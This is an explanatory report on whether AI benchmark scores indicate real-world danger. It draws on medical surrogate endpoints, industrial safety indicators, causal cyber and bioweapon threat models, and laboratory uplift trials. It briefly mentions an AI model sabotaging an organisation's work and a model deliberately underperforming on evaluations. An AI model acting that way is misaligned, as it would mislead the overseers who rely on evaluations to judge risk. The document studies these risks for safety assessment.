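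This matters because companies need to know whether this year's model is over a threshold that last year's was under, and the correlations are weakest as evidence for comparisons that close. Companies seldom need a benchmark to establish that a 2026 model is more dangerous than a 2022 one.

Epoch AI's *Claudiness* analysis raises the question of whether general capability is a single ability, so that improving it improves everything, or many separate abilities that rise together because developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. But Epoch AI found a small second pattern in the scores, which mostly separated Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were better at acting as agents and worse at vision and some hard maths, which Epoch AI takes as weak evidence for separate abilities.

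If benchmark scores reflect one underlying ability, a model's dangerous skills cannot far exceed the level its general index indicates, but if they reflect many, a developer could train a model heavily in one dangerous field while barely raising the index. A general index is therefore a much safer guide to general-purpose models than to specialised ones.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. In Batalis's example, naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, so the two questions give different evidence about someone's knowledge of geography. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help a person whose own experiment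 has failed. A well-made experiment can answer the question it was designed for and still leave the bigger one open, so Batalis doesn't mean this as an attack on the tests.

Some developers state the limits of their benchmark scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model scored 62.4 percent on the chemistry part of WMDP, against 78.2 percent for the best model in the comparison. It adds that the gap reflects answers to forced-choice questions and does not directly establish a difference in the ability to misuse chemistry. *Position* (2025) criticizes evaluators more generally for treating scores as measurements of a capability they have not defined. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53 percent came with any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

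None of the correlations above is between a test score and actual harm.

### What medicine asks of a substitute measure

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when the outcome they care about is slow or rare. They may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of waiting to see who dies. The statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), set out when a surrogate can replace the real outcome. Statisticians usually break his standard into four conditions, which translate to AI roughly as follows.

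| For a drug and a marker | For an AI model and a score |
| --- | --- |
| The drug changes the marker | A change in how a company builds its models changes the score |
| The drug changes the outcome | The same change alters how dangerous the models are |
| The marker goes with the outcome | Models with higher scores are more dangerous |
| Among patients with the same marker, the drug makes no further difference to the outcome | Among models with the same score, how the company built them makes no further difference to the danger |

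In symbols, the last condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. It requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate, which is much harder to meet than a requirement that the surrogate and outcome be correlated.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of a marker failing to show whether a treatment helps. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. CAST first gave patients the drugs, then included in its main comparison with placebo only those whose extra beats had been suppressed. Judged by the marker, the treatment worked for everyone in that comparison. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and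 flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The extra beats did go with a higher risk of death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways the marker did not capture.

Correlations across existing AI models, however many, cannot establish what happens when a developer changes how it makes its models. Suppose a developer removes hazardous documents from the training data and the model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test falls. If a user can supply the same documents in the prompt, the danger may have fallen much less than the score. If a developer instead gives a model better tools without changing its knowledge, its score on a multiple-choice test stays the same while the model becomes more useful to an attacker. To learn the effect of such a change, someone has to make it and measure both the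 score and the closest available proxy for real harm.

The comparison with medicine also starts to fail here. CAST counted deaths, and within two years it had recorded enough to settle the question for these two drugs, but nobody can run a trial that counts AI-assisted catastrophes. The closest substitute is an uplift study, which is also a surrogate because it measures success at a harmless laboratory task rather than at an attack.

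Prentice's standard is also stricter than some triggers need, because he was asking when a marker could replace the outcome altogether. An alert threshold only has to catch most of the dangerous models, and it can do this even if the score doesn't capture every route to harm. A missing route matters little if a high score only starts an investigation, but it matters a lot if a company uses a low score to clear a model built in a new way, because that is when the old relationship between score and danger is most likely to have changed.

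### What the injury rate at Texas City missed

Safety engineers in heavy industry distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which are meant to show that protection is weakening before anyone gets hurt. A frontier company has to rely on leading indicators because most of the harms it worries about have not happened, and it must act before they do.

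On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had been tracking its injury rate, which was low and falling. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that the company had mistaken this trend for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. An injury rate mostly reflects slips, falls and other accidents to individual workers. These accidents have different causes from an explosion, so a site can get better at preventing them while its pipes, valves and alarms deteriorate.

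A second instrument, the level gauge on a tower about 170 feet tall, failed in a way that may be even closer to the AI case. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation, the gauge covered only a short span within the bottom nine feet. It was also badly calibrated, and it showed the level slowly falling while operators overfilled the tower and the liquid rose past 150 feet. A saturated benchmark has the same limited range. Above a certain point, its score doesn't show how much further capability has risen, and it can look reassuring.

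So a company needs to check that its indicator measures part of the causal path to the accident it fears. Giving fewer rude or inaccurate answers makes a model better for users, but has little to do with whether it could help someone make a weapon. After Texas City, industry guidance encouraged companies to monitor the specific barriers that prevent disaster, such as by checking whether alarms work and how often pressure reaches a safety valve. The AI equivalent would be to identify what currently stops an attacker and test whether it still does.

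Refinery engineers can learn which indicators precede serious accidents more easily than AI companies can expect to. The physics of an overfilled tower doesn't change from year to year, and small leaks and near misses happen often enough to learn from. AI companies have few comparable incidents. They also face attackers, who can look for a way round whatever barrier the company is watching.

### How often an alarm is right

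Even an indicator on the right path misclassifies some models, and how much those errors matter depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones but also 20 percent of the safe ones.

Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. The test flags 95 of the dangerous models and 380 of the safe ones, so only 20 percent of the 475 flagged models are dangerous. Of the 1,525 models the test does not flag, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.3 percent.

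That reassuring figure is partly due to how few models are dangerous to begin with. Someone who called every model safe without testing any would be wrong only 5 percent of the time. But the test still adds a good deal, and it is better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies those odds by 4.75 (95 percent divided by 20 percent), to 1 to 4. An all-clear divides them by 16 (80 percent divided by 5 percent), to 1 to 304.

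This lopsidedness comes from setting the alarm threshold low so that it misses few dangerous models. A higher threshold would make the alarms more trustworthy, but the evaluators would miss more dangerous models. The table shows the effect of a higher threshold and of some other changes, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Models that are dangerous | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are wrong |
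| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 5% | 95% | 20% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Alarm set much higher | 5% | 50% | 1% | 72% | 2.6% |
| Testers draw out too little ability | 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Danger becomes common | 50% | 95% | 20% | 83% | 5.9% |
| Every model sets off the alarm | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% | No all-clears |

Poor elicitation is the most worrying case. It makes alarms rarer and slightly more reliable, so the test may appear to work better, but it makes an all-clear seven times as likely to be wrong. An all-clear also becomes less reliable as dangerous models become more common, even if the test stays the same.

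Adding more tests helps less when their results are correlated. If a second test made its mistakes independently of the first, a second all-clear would divide the odds by 16 again, to about 1 in 4,900. But two tests that rank models in nearly the same order may well miss the same dangerous models, and then the second all-clear adds very little. The high correlations that let a company run fewer tests also mean that ten reassuring scores can be little more informative than one.

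Doctors can estimate a medical test's error rates because they eventually find out who had the disease. Nobody has a list of which past AI models were dangerous, so nobody can estimate a benchmark's error rates in the same way. A company that clears a model because of a low score is relying on the benchmark to detect dangerous models without having measured how often it does.

In the last row, every model sets off the alarm, so the test no longer gives any of its valuable all-clears. An alarm is then right 5 percent of the time, no better than a guess made without the test. Every model can exceed the alarm threshold well before the benchmark is saturated. On one virology test, Anthropic treats a score above 0.221, the average for human experts, as notable. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, its predecessor Opus 4.7 scored 0.50 and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. All three exceed that mark, so it doesn't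 distinguish between them, although their scores still differ.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold or use harder questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, so harder questions can still be informative. But it is hard to say where the new threshold should go. Expert performance was a natural choice for the old one, and SecureBio reports that frontier models have now passed its human-expert baselines. Setting a threshold above that level requires some account of what a person could do with a model that scores 0.6 but not with one that scores 0.5. Anthropic no longer relies on tests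 to trigger its CB-1 protections, which cover known weapons. It applies them to new frontier models by default and has put developing better CB-2 tests ahead of improving the CB-1 ones.

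## How is a causal model of a threat built, and what can it tell?

Analysts have to trace how a model could lead to harm before they can say what a person could do with a model that scores 0.6 but not with one that scores 0.5. They usually divide an attack into stages, estimate the chance of success at each stage without AI, and estimate how much an AI model changes those chances. Nuclear power engineers have long analysed accidents in a similar way.

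SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the companies' frameworks, has published a detailed version of the method for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Choosing the actor, the target and the harm

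SaferAI started by listing possible attackers, targets and methods of attack. It grouped attackers using RAND's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Combining the lists gave about 560 possible attacks, far too many to model. The researchers dropped unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, and preferred kinds of attack that had been common in the past. They also kept only attacks where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That left nine scenarios, and they measured the harm from each in dollars per year.

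Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) presents its threat models in words rather than numbers. For each threat, it describes what might happen, what part AI would play, how much harm could follow and how likely it is. For known chemical and biological weapons, the actor is an individual or small group with modest resources. Anthropic gives reasons for its priorities that a benchmark score could not have supplied. It concentrates on biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It gives chemical weapons a lower priority because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, giving the authorities chances to notice. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons for now because those attackers are limited more by access to materials than by lack of knowledge.

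The actor can also be the AI model itself. In Anthropic's sabotage scenario, a model tampers with the work of a powerful organisation that uses it heavily. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if the model is unreliable at complex tasks and people review everything it does, but highly plausible if it routinely does important technical work with little oversight. So the estimate depends on both what the model can do and how much people trust it.

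### Dividing the attack into stages

SaferAI calculates the risk of each scenario as a product of four quantities:

expected annual harm = N × A × P × H

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. An AI model could raise any of the four.

P is usually the most complicated, so the researchers break it into stages, using a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives from MITRE, a US research organisation. They leave out any stage whose failure would not stop the attack. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with tests. But each split commits the analysts to a particular route, so an expert who could have judged the whole stage from experience may overlook other ways to complete it.

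The researchers based the baseline without AI mostly on data from the past two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. An expert reviewed each scenario. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has four stages, and that an attacker without AI has chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 of getting through them. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200.

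| What the AI model does | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole attempt | Compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | Same |
| Helps at stage 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 3 times |
| Helps at stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 1.8 times |
| Helps a little everywhere | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 5 times |
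| Solves everything except stage 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 times |

The second and third rows both add 40 percentage points to one stage, but the second triples the risk and the third less than doubles it. The risk rises in proportion to the ratio between the new chance of passing that stage and the old one. Making a stage easier can at most double the risk if attackers already pass it half the time, while making stage 3, the bottleneck, easier could raise the risk tenfold.

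The last two rows are less intuitive. A model that multiplies the chance of success at each stage by only 1.5 raises the overall chance fivefold, though someone who tested one stage at a time might dismiss each gain as modest. A model that gives no help at the bottleneck can still raise the risk twentyfold by removing every other obstacle. If a company tests only the bottleneck and finds that the model doesn't help there, that result caps the attacker's chance of success (at 0.1 in this case), but it doesn't show that the model makes no difference.

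The other quantities multiply in the same way. If 100 people each make one attempt a year, the baseline is one success every two years. A model that triples each person's chance of success and attracts another 100 people raises that to three successes a year.

### Two ways to find the bottleneck

Stage 3 is the bottleneck in the example because attackers are most likely to fail there. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead looked for the phases that take attackers the most time and money. They used more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks to help choose seven typical kinds of attack. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and money needed to repeat each phase of 13 major past attacks without AI. They counted a phase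 as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total. Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took about 36 percent of the resources on average.

The choice between cost and probability matters because the costs of an attack's steps add together, whereas their probabilities multiply. If a model made a phase with 36 percent of the cost free, an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out about 56 percent more attacks. If it made stage 3 of the example certain to succeed, ten times as many attempts would succeed. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they apply to more kinds of threat, and because adding up costs means converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. Cost still seems the more natural measure for criminals who attack repeatedly for profit, while probability suits someone who might get only one or two tries.

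Rodriguez and colleagues used the bottlenecks they identified to choose 50 unpublished hacking challenges for testing AI models. They found that evaluators had concentrated on testing whether models could exploit software flaws, and had tested phases such as gathering information and avoiding detection much less. Finding such gaps is one of the more useful things a causal model can do, because a list of scores does not show which tests are missing.

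### Turning a test score into a stage probability

The hardest step is estimating what an attacker could do with an AI model from what the model can do in a test. SaferAI considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark, spread across the range. They then asked experts to estimate the chance that a particular attacker with full access to a model would get through a particular stage of the attack, if a given task were the hardest the model could reliably do.

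The estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from people who know a field. SaferAI approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine took part. They considered one scenario, in which a criminal group demands ransoms from small companies. Ten quantities and five tasks meant up to 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in a session run by superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events, and then answered again.

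One scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and had one human expert look for implausible answers. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' stage probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the two groups' estimates of the added risk differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, which makes no sense if that model can do everything the weaker one can.

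Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI models of October 2025 had raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The experts had also replaced the wide, lopsided ranges in the baseline with narrower ones, which lowered the average. This narrowing has nothing to do with what AI does for attackers, so it would be a mistake to treat those two results as reassuring.

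Murray and colleagues describe how Righetti's estimates for GovAI apply similar reasoning to bioterrorism. Righetti starts from a hypothetical test result, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science undergraduates who can complete a very difficult laboratory task. Righetti then estimates how much that would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Anthropic cites this analysis when it argues that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack.

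### How one uncertain stage can swamp the answer

Every estimate comes with a range, so the final answer should have one too. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

In the invented example, suppose the analysts agree about stages 1, 2 and 4, but the probability of success at stage 3 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. The chance of a successful attempt then runs from 0.0005 to 0.025, a fiftyfold range that is much larger than the threefold effect of help at stage 2. Measuring stage 2 more precisely would hardly narrow this range, so the analysts should focus on stage 3.

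The threefold ratio still holds as long as the AI model does not affect stage 3, because the unknown number is then the same with and without AI and cancels out. A company could therefore have good evidence that its model triples a risk while having almost no idea how large the risk is. The ratio may be enough to decide which defences to improve first, but it can't show that the risk stays below a fixed annual limit.

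### When the stages depend on one another

Multiplying the stage probabilities can also give the wrong answer even when every number is right. For example, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 might be averages over all attackers, one in ten of whom is skilled.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled attackers (10%) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.323 |
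| Other attackers (90%) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0015 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.034 |

The chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets through every stage is about 0.034, nearly seven times the 0.005 found by multiplying the average chances of success at each stage. The product is too low because attackers who do well at one stage tend to do well at the next.

The remedy is to ask for the chance of success at each stage among those who have passed the earlier ones:

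P(all four) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × P(s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃)

In this case the four numbers become roughly 0.5, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.91, which do multiply to 0.034. SaferAI therefore asks its experts to assume that the attacker has succeeded at the previous stage. This is difficult because the experts have to remember that most attackers who reach stage 4 are unusually skilled.

A Bayesian network makes such shared causes explicit in a diagram, where each node stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. In the example, the attacker's skill would be a node with arrows to all four stages. Given new evidence, a computer can update all the other probabilities. Once an attacker has passed the first two stages, the chance that they are skilled rises from 10 percent to about 50 percent, and the chance that they will finish rises from 3 percent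 to about 27 percent.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using such networks to set thresholds. They object that current thresholds treat a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. Instead, the last node of the network could have several states, from low to intolerable risk, and a company would watch how the probability of each state changes. Analysts could vary one input at a time to see which new capability would bring the risk closest to the threshold, or assume the threshold has been crossed and work back to the most likely causes. The researchers do not set an actual threshold, and they consider how much risk is intolerable a question for society rather than statistics.

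SaferAI's scenarios are also Bayesian networks, with some links missing. For example, an easier attack would probably attract more attackers, but the network does not connect the ease of an attack to the number of attackers.

### Routes that nobody listed

A causal model includes only the routes that somebody thought of. If an attacker has two independent routes, with chances of success P₁ and P₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂). If the listed route has a chance of 0.005 and an unlisted one has a chance of 0.01, the true figure is about 0.015. In this case, overlooking a route causes as large an error as overlooking the AI model's help at stage 2.

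Modellers can add an allowance for unknown routes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before, but argue that wholly new attacks would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That was a reasonable prediction in December 2025, but most of those 12 months have now passed.

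The problem is worse for attacks that nobody has attempted because they were too difficult. The baseline number of attackers is then zero, and multiplying zero can't give the number there will be once AI makes the attack feasible. So the method works better for familiar dangers that AI increases than for new ones it creates.

Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from automated research was very low because its models were far from being able to automate the work fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it automated all of it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. An outsider could find this gap because Anthropic had written its reasoning down. That is probably the best reply to the objection about missing routes, though it helps only if somebody competent reads the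 argument in time.

### Experts who disagree and numbers that look exact

SaferAI's nine experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chance of success at each stage, and their disagreement about those quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some answers were hard to explain. For example, one expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had ignored the baseline.

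Averaging doesn't resolve such disagreements. If half the panel puts stage 3 of the example at 0.01 and the other half at 0.5, the average is about 0.26, which none of them believes. The higher estimate almost entirely determines that average. SaferAI keeps each expert's estimates together in the simulation, so the spread of the final results still reflects the separate views.

Modellers reply that with numbers, experts can at least see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may have estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred without noticing. If they estimate each stage, they can see, for example, that they agree about three stages and disagree about the fourth. For biology, Anthropic identifies one such dispute among experts, over the importance of tacit knowledge (the practical skill that lets someone turn theory into working results).

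A risk estimate in dollars can look much more precise than it is, and rare disasters make this worse. When Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the cost of the last phase of an attack, the figure was $525,000 with the SolarWinds attack of 2020 included and $16,500 without it. SaferAI's ranges cover the experts' uncertainty about average damage but not the full range of possible outcomes. Murray and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimate the total when a few huge attacks cause most of the harm.

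They defend numbers because a vague forecast can never be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and damage doesn't rise, its builders have to revise it. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for using them as triggers. The method is meant to support statements such as "we are 90 percent confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which a regulator could compare with a limit. But in the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which scenario or stage to deal with first.

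### No attacks to calibrate against

In cyber security, experts can check their intuitions against decades of incident reports. Anterola and colleagues point out that no comparable record exists for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never happened. They recommend panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who can interpret test results.

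A record with no attacks is some evidence about the risk, but it sets only a loose upper limit. If 30 years pass without an attack, statisticians can rule out an annual chance above roughly 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After three years without one, they can rule out only a chance above 63 percent. The estimate depends on the years in which attackers could have used highly capable AI models, and there have been few of them.

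Murray and colleagues plan to predict the results of cyber uplift studies and then compare their predictions with the actual results. One of their scenarios also implies that once AI models can do everything in BountyBench, each group of a certain type should launch substantially more ransomware attacks. Security firms could check this, but the cause of any increase would be hard to establish because AI models keep improving while attackers and defenders change what they do.

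Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether specialists agree with the structure of the network, whether its results match those of red-teaming, and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from the information available beforehand. Failing any of these tests would be a reason to doubt a causal model, but a model that passed them all could still be wrong by a large factor about an attack that has never occurred. Researchers are unsure whether the people supplying the estimates are good at the task. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps at a given stage of a cyberattack.

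### Scores as inputs

Most of these causal models still rely on benchmark scores to describe what the AI model can do.

| Method | What it estimates | What represents the AI model's ability | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murray and colleagues, cyber | Attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage | Tasks from Cybench and BountyBench | A range for annual damage |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, cyber | The cost of each phase | 50 hacking challenges aimed at bottlenecks | The phases where AI could cut costs most |
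| Jackson and colleagues, cyber | The probability of each level of risk | Benchmarks, red-teaming and other evaluations | How close a threshold is |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Likelihood and size of harm, in words | Biology tests, red-teaming and an uplift trial | A rating of "very low but not negligible" |

The reasons for using benchmarks are mostly practical. Analysts learn more from uplift studies and red-teaming, but these are expensive, and their results apply to one AI model that a newer one soon replaces. Anyone can run a benchmark on each new model and look up the corresponding risk in a table. SaferAI's experts also gave estimates for abilities that no model had yet shown, so the table can also be used to forecast the risk from more capable models.

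Faults in the benchmark carry over into the causal model. SaferAI found no suitable test of the ability to deceive people, which matters in several of its scenarios, so it used hacking tasks as a stand-in. Poor elicitation, or an AI model that deliberately underperforms, is a bigger danger because it makes every stage estimate based on the scores too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if they added it to the network. Saturation is also a problem. The experts' estimates stop at the benchmark's hardest task, so once an AI model can do that task, the estimated risk stays the same however much better the next model is.

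Anthropic's models did well on the biology tests it could run, but the company found it hard to tell how much they would help someone attempting a complex project over several months. Part of the difficulty is the dispute over tacit knowledge, but Anthropic is also unsure how skilled the attackers would be and has to test models on harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It used its written threat model to decide which abilities to worry about, but relied largely on automated test scores to decide which models got the stronger safeguards. Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it has required those safeguards for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judges by comparing scores.

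Later in 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination*, written by outside reviewers, examined Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos 5.1. By then the question was whether the model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, the concern behind the CB-2 threshold. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for this dated from May. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more studies with human participants and carry out independent risk assessments.

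## Do high biology scores mean that a novice can do more in the laboratory?

Biology has the best-documented comparison between how models score and what people can do with them. By 2025 a model had beaten nearly all the specialists who took a hard virology test. That summer, researchers gave models of the same generation to novices in a real laboratory, and the novices completed the main tasks no more often than people who had only the internet.

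### The test that models passed

Researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well test-takers can help troubleshoot virology experiments. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and test-takers have to pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of answering a four-statement question correctly, and a 1 in 1,024 chance on a ten-statement question.

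Virologists answered about 22 percent of the questions correctly on the virology test where Claude Mythos Preview later scored 0.574. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of them, even in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

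Memorising a textbook helps less on this test than on most, but the expert who wrote each question has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the right technical terms. A novice with a failed experiment has to do all of that before a model can help, and then has to judge the answer and carry it out by hand. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question.

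### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of this question so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. There were 39 four-hour sessions. Half the participants were studying or had studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

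The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using AI models.

The tasks used harmless materials to simulate stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

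Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with either a large drop or a large gain.

The models looked more useful on individual tasks. About 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference for any other task.

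They then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, and the internet group did better on the other, the last step of assembling DNA. The 21 results are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few people who got an early start could put the model group ahead at many steps in a row.

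Hong and colleagues combined all this evidence in a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how likely different sizes of effect are, given the data. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the models helped at all was about 86 percent. Even for the core sequence, where the group with AI models had done slightly worse, the estimate was 1.32, because the analysis also uses results from the other tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its results are more useful for planning the next trial than for settling the question.

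### What nine successes can show

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks. They recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size, but only nine people finished across both groups. If two more people in the model group had finished, it would have been ahead of the internet group.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The success rate in the internet group was 6.6 percent. If models doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen to about 12 percent, and this trial would probably have missed the effect because its power was about 36 percent. If models tripled the odds, the rate would have risen to about 17 percent, and the power would have been about 73 percent.

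The earlier arithmetic about imperfect alarms also applies here. A trial like this would find no significant gap at least 95 percent of the time if models made no difference, and 64 percent of the time if they doubled the odds of success. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now favour "no difference" by only about 1.5 to 1. If the alternative were a tripling, the ratio would be about 3.5 to 1. The actual result favours "no difference" slightly more strongly than these ratios suggest, because the model group did a little worse than the internet group.

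Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for the models of mid-2025. But the trial can't rule out a doubling, and even that might be important in a causal threat model.

The trial also can't show that novices pose little danger. About one participant in 17 completed all three core tasks, with or without AI, which is more than some readers might expect from people with so little experience. The participants had big advantages over a real attacker, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and set each stage as a separate task. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study between sessions, which the participants were not allowed to do.

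### Better answers on a computer

Novices with models from about the same period did far better on computer-based tasks than novices without them. Zhang, Knight and their co-authors, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, compared the two groups on eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

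Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without them, which is a large improvement. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models, which was above the experts' average. With models, they also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The study had few participants, though. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered all the shorter questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the long computing tasks, usually one each.

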